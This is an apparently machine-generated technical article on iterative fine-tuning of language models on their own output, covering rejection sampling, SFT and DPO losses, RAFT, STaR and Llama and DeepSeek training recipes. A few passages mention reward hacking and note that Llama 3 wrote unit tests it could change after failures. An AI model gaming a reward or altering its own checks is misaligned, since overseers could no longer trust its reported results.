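# Iterative fine-tuning on self-generated data: rejection sampling and preference optimisation, with and without an external reward

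## How a generate, filter and retrain loop works

Iterative fine-tuning on self-generated data is a family of methods for training a language model on its own output. The model answers a large set of prompts, usually several times each. Developers use a filter or a ranking to select the better answers, retrain the model on them, and have the retrained model answer the prompts again. One pass of generating, selecting and retraining is called a round or, in many papers, an iteration.

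The motive is mostly that human data is expensive. Experts take a long time to write good worked solutions to hard problems, and a model can generate thousands of attempts in the meantime. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, got round this bottleneck with only two capabilities, sampling from the model and scoring the samples. Sampling is easy, and the methods differ in how they score. The scoring matters because a model's own output seems to contain nothing that the model did not already have. An answer key brings in outside information each round, but if the model scores its own answers, it is much less clear where an improvement would come from or whether it would last.

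### One round on one problem

Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Language models write one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

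Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written.

In this invented example, the prompt is a school maths problem: "A train covers 180 km in 2 hours 15 minutes. What is its average speed in km/h?" The answer in the answer key is 80. The policy is a probability distribution over responses, so sampling from it repeatedly gives different responses. Five samples might look like this.

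| Sample | Working | Final answer | Matches the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 h 15 min is 2.25 h; 180 ÷ 2.25 | 80 | yes |
| B | Nine quarter-hours at 20 km each, four of them to the hour | 80 | yes |
| C | Leaves out the 15 minutes; 180 ÷ 2 | 90 | no |
| D | Takes 2 h 15 min as 2.15 h; 180 ÷ 2.15 | 83.7 | no |
| E | 180 ÷ 2 = 90, minus 10 "for the extra quarter-hour" | 80 | yes |

A verifier is a procedure that marks a response right or wrong. This one compares the final answer with the key, so it passes A, B and E and rejects C and D. Drawing many responses and keeping only those that pass is called rejection sampling. E is a false positive because its method makes no sense but happens to give 80. No check on final answers alone can catch this error.

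The developers repeat this for every problem in the training set, pool the surviving responses and retrain the policy on them. A problem on which every sample fails contributes nothing to that round. Retraining makes solutions like A and B more probable, but unfortunately also solutions like E. In the next round, a larger share of samples should be correct, and the policy may solve some problems for which all five earlier samples were wrong.

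### The two losses

The simplest way to retrain is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a set of chosen responses. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the training set. The loss is zero for a response that the policy would give with certainty, and it grows as the response's probability shrinks. Developers use the same loss on human-written solutions. Singh and colleagues build the filter into it by multiplying each response's term by a reward $r(x,y)$, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The terms for C and D are then zero, which leaves ordinary SFT on A, B and E.

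Discarding C and D also discards the information that they are wrong. A preference pair keeps it: two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, for instance A over D. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a loss for such pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

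The chosen response is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen, and is normally a copy of the policy taken after SFT and before DPO. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developers set. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more probable a response is under the current policy than under the reference model.

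Before the first update, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of D, the difference between the two logarithms becomes log 4 and the loss on the pair falls to about 0.626.

The loss comes out of an older and more laborious procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score, and then use RL to maximise that score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between policy and reference, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The best possible policy for this objective has a known form: the reference distribution, with each response reweighted by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and the whole divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Rafailov and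 colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible in practice because it means summing over every possible response. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human preferences, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. This depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Substituting the result into the loss for training a reward model gives the DPO loss. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, but it still relies on the judgement of whoever or whatever labelled the pairs.

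The reference model is the baseline for measuring each change in probability, and the policy is also constrained to stay close to it. In the RLHF objective, this constraint keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing to a few high-scoring answers. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the constraint. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift in the two probabilities is enough to push $\sigma$ close to 1, after which the pair has little further effect on training.

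The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so in the numerical example it would be the same if A's probability halved and D's fell to an eighth of its original value. The policy would then rank the pair better but produce A less often. This matters for reasoning tasks and is one reason some later methods add an NLL term on the chosen response.

### Where the selection signal can come from

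Neither loss contains any notion of quality. Both take the selection as given, so the source of the selection decides what a round can teach. The possible sources run, roughly, from most to least independent of the policy:

1. An answer key or a set of unit tests. Someone fixed it before the policy wrote anything, and a program does the checking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that such a check removes a component that training could otherwise game, the learned reward model. It covers only tasks whose outcome a program can check.
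2. Human ratings. People's judgement does not depend on the policy's weights, although raters see only what the policy happens to produce. They are also slow and expensive, which makes fresh ratings in every round hard to afford.
3. A learned reward model. Developers usually fit it to human comparisons with the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, so the human judgement arrives second-hand. The network often starts out as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, as Rafailov and colleagues note, which makes it something of a relative of the policy it scores.
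4. The model's own judgement. The policy, or an earlier copy of it, grades the responses. People may still write the grading instructions, but the grader can share the blind spots of the writer.
5. Agreement among the model's samples. The most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label, an answer from the model that developers then treat as correct. In the train example 80 wins with three votes out of five, and the vote does as well as the key. Had most samples made D's mistake, the target would have been 83.7.
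6. None. Developers retrain on whatever the model writes.

Answer keys, tests, human ratings and separately trained reward models are external signals because their information about quality does not come from the model being trained. The boundaries between types of signal are not sharp. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the field's move from strictly checkable rewards towards "semi-verifiable" ones, where an imperfect verifier grades a response against a rubric. Such a verifier falls somewhere between an answer key and a reward model. The order of self-judgement and voting is also debatable, though voting does not involve a separate judgement of quality that could itself be wrong.

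### From self-training to RAFT

Training a system on its own output is much older than language models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern in noise. With a teacher, the machine converges to the optimal detector. Scudder replaced the teacher with the machine's own output and found that the machine no longer converges to the optimum, but that "in any practical case it performs almost as well".

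Thirty years later Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied a similar idea to telling apart the senses of a word. His main example uses 7,538 occurrences of "plant". The procedure first labels the 82 found near the seed word "life" as the living kind and the 106 found near "manufacturing" as factories, which leaves 98% unlabelled. A classifier trained on these examples then labels the rest. Those it labels with a probability above a threshold join the training set, and the procedure repeats until the unlabelled remainder stops shrinking. Accuracy exceeded 96% in Yarowsky's tests. The outside information was limited to the seed words and the fact that a word almost always keeps one sense within a document, which the procedure could use to correct its own wrong labels. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe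 the same procedure as the general form of the method, with confident pseudo-labels added to the labelled data before each retraining.

Expert iteration produces better answers than the model being trained would give alone, whereas a classifier's confidence can only help select among labels. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network, the apprentice, to imitate the moves of a slow tree search, the expert, in the board game Hex. They then used the apprentice to steer the next search towards promising moves, which gave a stronger expert to imitate. Search guided by an apprentice network won 97% of games against plain search, while doubling the number of simulations in plain search gave a win rate of 56%. The external signal is the rules of Hex, which determine who has won. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places AlphaZero,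 which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, in the same pattern. Singh and colleagues explain that in the language-model versions, repeated sampling replaces tree search, and the policy learns to imitate the combination of itself and a filter, which is a better solver than the policy alone.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to human preferences in *RAFT*, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning. In each round they took a batch of 2,048 prompts, sampled $K$ responses to each, scored them with a reward model and ran SFT on the best response to each prompt. They repeated this until the reward levelled off, which took 10 to 12 rounds with $K$ at 16 or 32. Because RAFT selects responses by rank, the scale of the reward does not matter. Every prompt also contributes a response, even when all $K$ are bad, whereas a verifier would have kept none.

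Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B with a dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies. Their reward model reached 75.48% accuracy on held-out comparisons. With $K = 32$, RAFT raised the mean reward from 0.772 after SFT to 2.294, while PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard RL algorithm in RLHF, reached 2.077. Because the same reward model had selected RAFT's training data, human comparisons on 100 prompts are better evidence. People preferred RAFT in 66 cases and PPO in 14, with 20 ties. Against a PPO run that was allowed to move further from the reference model, RAFT's lead narrowed to 44 against 32. The comparison is not quite even, because they trained RAFT with full fine-tuning but PPO with a memory-saving method that trains only a small set of added weights. RAFT's lower memory use is part of its appeal, since it needs only one model in memory at a time, while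 PPO typically needs four.

### How the loop differs from online reinforcement learning

In all the language-model loops above, the policy that generates the samples stays fixed while developers train on them, whereas online reinforcement learning draws fresh samples from the current policy at nearly every update. Singh and colleagues consider this the key difference between their method and standard RL. They chose to work in rounds because continually generating new samples takes a lot of compute for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) note in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* that rounds also let developers inspect the stored samples for reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. The drawback is that late in a round, the policy is learning from responses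 generated by an outdated version of itself.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) places offline, iterative and online training on one scale, according to how many updates the trained model receives between synchronisations with the sampling model. Offline training, as in the original DPO, never synchronises the two. The iterative loop synchronises them once per round, and online RL does so after every update.

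Reasoning models are now mostly post-trained with online methods. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer as it did for the train problem, the dominant paradigm for post-training them, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* makes a similar assessment. One widely used algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt, then raises the probability of the better ones and also lowers that of the worse ones.

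It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the more elaborate algorithm. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared GRPO and PPO with RAFT, which trains only on positively rewarded samples, and found RAFT competitive with both. GRPO's main benefit in those experiments came from filtering out prompts on which every response was wrong.

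## How rejection sampling chooses the training data

The term rejection sampling comes from statistics, where it means a procedure for sampling from a distribution $q$ when one can only draw from an easier distribution, $\pi$. A statistician finds a constant $c$ such that $q(y) \le c\,\pi(y)$ for every $y$, draws a $y$ from $\pi$, and keeps it with probability $q(y)/(c\,\pi(y))$. The samples she keeps follow $q$ exactly.

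Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how the name "rejection sampling" carried over from statistics to language models. The current model is the distribution that is easy to sample from, high-quality responses are the target distribution, and a reward model filters the samples. The analogy is loose because developers usually don't compute an acceptance probability and never define the target distribution explicitly. Lambert describes the method as one of the most widely used and least documented in preference fine-tuning, with no canonical implementation.

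### What a right/wrong test does to the policy

If the filter is a right/wrong test, the loose version and the textbook version coincide. Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. The solve rate $p$ is the probability that a single sample passes, and the policy conditioned on being correct is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

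The ratio $q/\pi$ is either 0 or $1/p$, so the constant $c$ can be $1/p$, and the standard acceptance probability, $q/(c\pi)$, equals $r(x,y)$. The sampler therefore keeps every output that passes and discards the rest. It takes $1/p$ draws on average to get one accepted output. Singh and colleagues derive the same distribution using expectation-maximisation.

The filter doesn't change the proportions among correct responses. If the policy writes solution A to the train problem three times as often as solution B, A will appear about three times as often in the training data. Lucky guesses like E also stay in the data.

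The KL divergence measures how far this distribution lies from the policy. It is the average, over samples from $q$, of the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under $q$ than under $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \ln \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \ln \frac{1}{p} = -\ln p.$$

The sum simplifies to $-\ln p$ because every kept response becomes more probable by the same factor, $1/p$. A problem with a solve rate of 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.11, one with 0.5 gives 0.69, and one with 0.05 gives 3.0. No other distribution made up only of correct responses is closer to the policy, because the divergence of any such distribution $q'$ from $\pi$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(q' \,\|\, q) - \ln p$, and the first term is never negative. The filtered distribution is therefore the smallest change to the policy that removes all wrong answers, although SFT on a finite number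 of samples moves the policy only part of the way there.

When developers pick the best of $N$ responses by reward-model score, their choice of $N$ sets the divergence between the winner's distribution and the policy. If no two scores tie, this divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ for every prompt, which is 1.4 for 10 samples and 2.4 for 30. With a verifier, the divergence depends instead on the difficulty of the problem, and drawing more samples only approximates the same target distribution more closely.

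### Three problems with thirty samples each

The difference in difficulty also affects the composition of the training set. For example, developers might draw 30 samples each for an easy, a medium and a hard problem, with solve rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. The last two columns show the effect of keeping at most 10 solutions per problem.

| Problem | Solve rate | Expected keepers | Share of the data | Expected keepers, cap of 10 | Share, cap of 10 |
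|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 27 | 62.1% | 10 | 46.6% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 15 | 34.5% | just under 10 | 46.4% |
| Hard | 0.05 | 1.5 | 3.4% | 1.5 | 7.0% |

Without a cap on the number of samples kept per problem, most of the data comes from the problem that the policy almost always solves. With a 5% success rate and 30 samples per round, the hard problem yields at least one accepted sample with probability $1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$, so it adds no data in roughly one round out of five.

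The cap doubles the hard problem's share only by reducing the number of solutions kept from the other two. It has no effect on the number kept from problems with solve rates well below one third, because 30 samples rarely produce 10 correct solutions to them. Getting 10 correct solutions to the hard problem would take about 200 samples. Singh and colleagues also use a cap of 10 per problem.

### The gradient of p and the gradient of log p

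The share of the data matters because it determines what the training step tries to increase. The gradient $\nabla$ of a quantity is the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ so that the quantity rises fastest. For any probability, $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, so the gradient of the solve rate is

$$\nabla p = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

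An SFT step moves the weights along $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ for each response in the training set. If the developers keep every correct response, with no cap per problem, a problem with $N$ samples contributes $N \nabla p$ on average, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering it correctly. Training on this data therefore follows the gradient of $p$, summed over the problems.

Now suppose that they give each problem the same total weight, by averaging over its correct responses before combining the problems. The average over correct responses alone is the expression above divided by $p$:

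$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big|\, \text{correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p.$$

Dividing by $p$ multiplies the easy problem's contribution by 1.1, the medium one's by 2 and the hard one's by 20.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived both results as part of a wider one. They showed that several popular algorithms for right/wrong rewards perform gradient ascent on different increasing functions of the solve rate. They also showed that when training draws $N$ samples per problem and skips problems with no correct response, the multiplier is $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$, which is $1/p$ times the chance of finding at least one correct response. For the hard problem with 30 samples, it is about 15.7 instead of 20. The multiplier can never exceed $N$, so equal weighting cannot make up for a solve rate that is almost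 zero. An unbiased gradient of $\log p$ requires sampling each problem until a set number of correct responses has appeared, however many samples that takes. An idealised form of GRPO ascends the arcsine of $\sqrt{p}$, with multipliers of 3.3, 2 and 4.6 for the three problems, so it favours the hard one much less than $\log p$ does.

These identities hold at the start of a round, when the policy being trained is still the one that generated the samples. By the end of a long SFT run, they hold only roughly.

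The share of the data also overstates the influence of easy problems. Suppose training could shift the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, separately for each problem. The gradient of $p$ with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 for the easy problem, 0.25 for the medium one and 0.05 for the hard one. The easy problem supplies 62% of the data, but its gradient is less than half that of the medium one because the policy already gives its solutions a high probability. For $\log p$ the gradient is $1-p$, which gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95. Singh and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This fits the analysis reasonably well, although real problems share the same weights, so improvement on one spills over to others.

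It is unclear whether developers should prefer $\log p$. Davis and Recht see no reason to favour any function of $p$ over $p$ itself. A flexible enough policy, trained to convergence, would reach the same optimum under all of these functions, putting all its probability on correct answers. The choice matters when training stops early or the policy cannot fit everything, and they say its practical effect in those cases is hard to predict.

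Noise in the verifier is another reason not to tilt the training data strongly toward hard problems. Suppose 2 in 100 responses to each of the three problems reach the right number by luck. These lucky responses make up about 2% of the kept responses on the easy problem, but 40% on the hard one. If the developers pool all the kept responses, the hard problem's lucky ones are about 1.4% of the training data. If they give each problem equal weight instead, those responses carry about 13% of the total weight.

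### Rules for selecting responses

When a test scores each response as 0 (wrong) or 1 (right), developers have little to decide beyond how to weight the problems. Singh and colleagues point out that any threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same responses. A reward model gives a continuous score, so developers also have to choose a threshold.

The simplest rule is to keep every response that scores above a fixed threshold. The training set can then contain many responses to one prompt and none to another. ReST raises the threshold in steps within a round, so later training passes use fewer but better responses. One reason to raise the threshold is that, as the policy improves, nearly all of its responses score above a threshold that was strict at first.

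RAFT takes the best response to each prompt, which gives every prompt equal weight, however poor its best response is. Lambert contrasts this rule with taking the best responses across all prompts. In an example with five prompts and four responses to each, the best scores per prompt are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall excludes the fifth prompt and adds a second response to the third, with a score of 0.7.

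The usual loss for training a reward model depends only on score differences within a prompt, so a 0.7 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 0.7 on another. This can make fixed thresholds and overall rankings unreliable, because they compare scores across prompts. The best-per-prompt rule avoids the problem because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

Lambert also suggests a control for both rules, training a second model on the same number of responses picked at random. If the model trained on the high-scoring responses does no better, the reward model has not helped.

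Removing duplicates addresses a different weakness. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that the candidates a language model produces for one prompt often differ in wording but mean much the same. The 27 correct solutions to an easy problem may use only two or three methods. Deduplication removes the most solutions from such problems, so it acts as a soft cap. It also gives rare correct solutions a larger share of the training set than of the policy's output, whereas a plain filter preserves the proportions among correct responses.

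Some rules select prompts by difficulty as well as selecting responses. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which deals with models for embodied tasks such as robotics, samples several responses to each problem. It keeps the problems on which some samples succeed and others fail, adds a limited proportion of those on which all succeed, and excludes those on which all fail. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* similarly drops prompts whose responses are all wrong or all right, but in a policy-gradient method. It reports better stability and more improvement for a given KL divergence from the starting model.

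Such labels depend on the number of samples, though. With four samples each, the easy problem in the table is labelled "all correct" about 66% of the time and the hard one "all wrong" about 81% of the time. With 30 samples, these figures fall to 4% and 21%. The model may therefore be able to solve some problems that were excluded as unsolvable after four attempts.

On long tasks, discarding every failure can waste most of the data. A software agent may take dozens of sensible steps and then submit a patch that fails one test. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to judge each step of the failed runs. It kept the wrong steps in the context but excluded them from the loss, so that the trained model could learn to recover from an error without learning to make it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, discarding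 the failed runs raised the share of resolved tasks by 2.4%, and filtering them step by step raised it by 3.7%, to a total of 32.2%. The gain is modest, and the method relies on a model's judgement where previously only the test suite was used.

### Temperature and the number of samples

No selection rule can pick a response that the policy never wrote. Developers control the range of candidates mainly through temperature and the number of samples. A language model computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the probabilities depend on the scores:

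$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.7$ the less likely token falls to about 4%, and at $T = 1.3$ it rises to about 16%. Over the hundreds of tokens in a solution, these shifts determine whether 30 samples include several approaches or all use the same one. A higher temperature also produces more errors, and past some point the solve rate drops faster than variety grows. At any temperature other than 1, the kept samples come from a sharpened or flattened version of the policy, so the gradient results above hold only approximately.

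The number of samples matters most for hard problems. At a solve rate of 0.05, a 95% chance of at least one correct sample requires 59 samples. At a rate of 0.01, it requires 299. With a reward model, the best score keeps rising as $N$ grows. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, plots the maximum and median reward for 1 to 100 samples per prompt. The maximum rises while the median stays flat, and Meta's researchers interpret the gap as the potential gain from training on the best response. However, the same reward model measures that gain, and more samples also mean more chances to find a response that it overrates. Lambert makes the related point that extra samples help only if the reward model can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

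The best temperature changes from round to round. For the Llama 2 model that had been through RLHF, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples, and the Llama 2 report recommends readjusting it as training proceeds. This is probably because each round makes the policy's responses less varied, so it takes a higher temperature to get the same variety. A higher temperature also produces more bad responses for the reward threshold to filter out. *B-STaR* (2024) varied the two settings together for this kind of fine-tuning and settled on a temperature of 1.1 with a reward threshold of −0.1 as a stable combination.

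### Recipes in released models

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2, using only rejection sampling through the fourth and adding PPO on top for the fifth. In each round, the latest 70-billion-parameter model generated several responses to every prompt, and Meta fine-tuned on the response that the best available reward model scored highest. Annotators kept supplying new comparisons, which Meta used to retrain this external reward model between rounds. Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 models on the 70B model's selected responses, which is distillation (training one model on another's output) rather than self-training.

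At first, each round used only samples from the round before. Selection by the reward model did not preserve every capability, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines in poems. To fix this, Meta mixed in top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds. Meta reported a considerable improvement but gave no figures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each combining rejection sampling with DPO. Annotators first compare responses from two models and mark how strongly they prefer one. Meta trains a reward model on these comparisons. The best model so far, or the best one for a particular skill, then generates 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selects one. Meta fine-tunes the pre-trained model on the selected responses together with other data, then runs DPO on the result, mostly with the newest comparisons, because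 these are closest to the current policy's outputs. The DPO loss uses $\beta = 0.1$ and adds an NLL term on the chosen response with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep that response's probability from falling, as it can under plain DPO. Finally, Meta averages the weights of several variants and uses the improved models to generate samples for the next round.

After choosing the best response, Meta filtered the data further. It used rules to remove tics such as excessive exclamation marks and to limit the number of apologies. The reward model and Llama 3 itself then each scored examples for quality. An example counted as high quality if it was in the top quarter of reward model scores or received the maximum rating from Llama 3. The two measures often disagreed, and Meta kept examples that passed either one. To remove near-duplicates, Meta grouped similar dialogues, sorted each group by quality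 times difficulty, and went down the list keeping only dialogues sufficiently different from those already kept.

The Llama 3 report also gives a practical example of the problem in the three-problem table. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave responses containing code up to two points, one for correctness and one for style, and Meta at first kept only responses that earned both. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because this strict filter removed a disproportionate number of challenging prompts. Meta restored the balance by revising responses to the hardest prompts until they passed, since a cap on easy problems could not have restored it on its own.

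Training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own generated code did not help and could even make it worse. Meta then ran the code through a parser, a linter (a program that detects common coding errors) and unit tests, and had the model revise what failed. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and were corrected this way. This produced about a million dialogues, out of more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. The model also wrote the unit tests and could change them after a failure, so the external signal came from executing the code, not from an independent standard of what it should do.

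*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses rejection sampling once, between two stages of online RL. The model from the first stage wrote several responses to each reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek's researchers kept only the correct ones. They checked answers with fixed rules where possible, and otherwise had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the response with a reference answer. Because the RL model's output was sometimes hard to read, they also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, even when the answer was correct. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which the researchers added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. Mathematics makes up 49% of the combined set and code 26%.

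The same arrangement appears in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for agents that act in the physical world. After a first RL stage, the model wrote only four candidate solutions per query, and three filters reduced them to about a million examples of long reasoning. The developers trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these examples, then started the second RL stage from that copy. One reason the report gives is that RL improves reasoning but is an inefficient way to spread it across many kinds of task. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, four samples have only a 19% chance of including a correct solution. A large pool of queries can make up for the lost volume, but hard problems remain underrepresented.

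Many 2026 pipelines still filter samples, but the samples come from a model other than the one being trained. In *Marathoner* (2026), a much stronger model, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 agent tasks under three software harnesses, the programs that let a model use tools. Filtering by task reward left 40,820 successful runs, split almost evenly among the harnesses, which were used to fine-tune the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B. *Marathoner* also calls this rejection sampling, but the kept runs follow Kimi K3's distribution conditioned on success. The result that the target lies only $-\ln p$ away from the policy therefore no longer applies, and the student can learn solutions it would practically never have written itself.

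## Keeping solutions that reach the known answer: STaR and ReST-EM

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), trains a language model to write out its reasoning, called a rationale, before it answers. Large datasets of questions and final answers already existed, but they lacked rationales. In STaR, the policy writes its own solutions rather than learning from a stronger model's, and the outside information is a list of final answers and about ten worked examples.

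### The STaR algorithm

Each round has four steps.

1. The current model sees the worked examples and then a question, and writes one rationale and one answer. It decodes greedily, which means that it always takes the most probable next token.
2. If the answer matches the key, the rationale goes into the training set.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model gets the question again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. If the new rationale ends in that answer, it also goes into the training set, but without the hint, as though the model had found the solution unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalisation.
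4. The developers fine-tune the original pre-trained model on everything they kept, and the result writes the rationales for the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy levels off. In one hinted prompt, the question is where people put their grapes just before checking out, and the option "grocery cart" is marked "CORRECT", so the model only has to supply an argument that leads to that answer.

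Because of step 4, no weights carry over from one round to the next. Each round's model improves the next only by generating a better training set for it. Zelikman and colleagues restarted training each round to avoid overfitting, since a continually trained model would see much the same questions dozens of times.

Without rationalisation, the loop approximates a policy gradient on the expected number of correct answers. The filter removes the gradient of every wrong sample, which leaves the $\nabla p$ of the previous section. The match is only approximate because the loop uses greedy decoding, which gives a low-variance estimate but produces only one solution per problem, and takes several training steps on the same batch.

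### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, examples with answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| None, examples with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
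| Fine-tuned to give the answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the result comes close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The STaR score is somewhat inflated, because Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until it saturated and reported the best development-set score. It also depends on including worked examples in the fine-tuning prompts. When the team left these out, STaR without rationalisation reached only 60.9%, hardly better than training on bare answers.

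The STaR paper also tested whether the reasoning itself had improved. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the earlier one (p = 0.039), which is weak evidence that the reasoning improved.

The GSM8K scores are now of historical interest only, but they show that the loop can start from few correct solutions. If the training problems are about as hard as the test problems, a 3.1% success rate gives roughly 230 usable solutions from 7,473 problems. After 36 rounds, the model was training on solutions to 25% of the problems. Rationalisation hardly helped here and supplied only 0.5% of the training problems.

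Rationalisation helped much more with addition. GPT-J had to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and carry. Before training, it got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. Without rationalisation, it did badly on $n$-digit sums until it was good at sums with $n-1$ digits. With rationalisation, it learned several lengths at once, and two-digit accuracy rose to 32% after a single round. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, against 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any working.

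### Why the loop stalls

A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training set, so the model can only get better at it by learning from other problems. This works in the arithmetic task because a three-digit sum is mostly a two-digit sum with one more column. When the remaining problems have less in common with the solved ones, the loop stops improving the model. Greedy decoding makes this worse, because a problem that the model solves in 30% of samples may never yield a solution if the most probable response is wrong.

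GPT-2, a much smaller model, could not even get started on the arithmetic problems. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that the initial model has to perform above chance. On open-ended problems, a model that solves almost nothing gives the filter almost nothing to keep. On multiple-choice questions, some of a guessing model's answers pass the filter, but the accepted rationales are no better than the rejected ones. Zelikman and colleagues expect trouble on yes/no questions for the same reason, since half of all guesses pass.

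Rationalisation is meant to produce training data from unsolved problems by giving the model the answer as a hint. Plain rejection sampling keeps correct solutions in the proportions in which the policy writes them. With the hint, the model instead samples rationales that it finds plausible given the answer, some of which it would almost never write otherwise. A strict policy-gradient estimate would reweight these samples to correct for the hint, but STaR gives them the same weight as the others. The model therefore trains on solutions that may lie far from its own distribution, which can teach it something new but is also risky.

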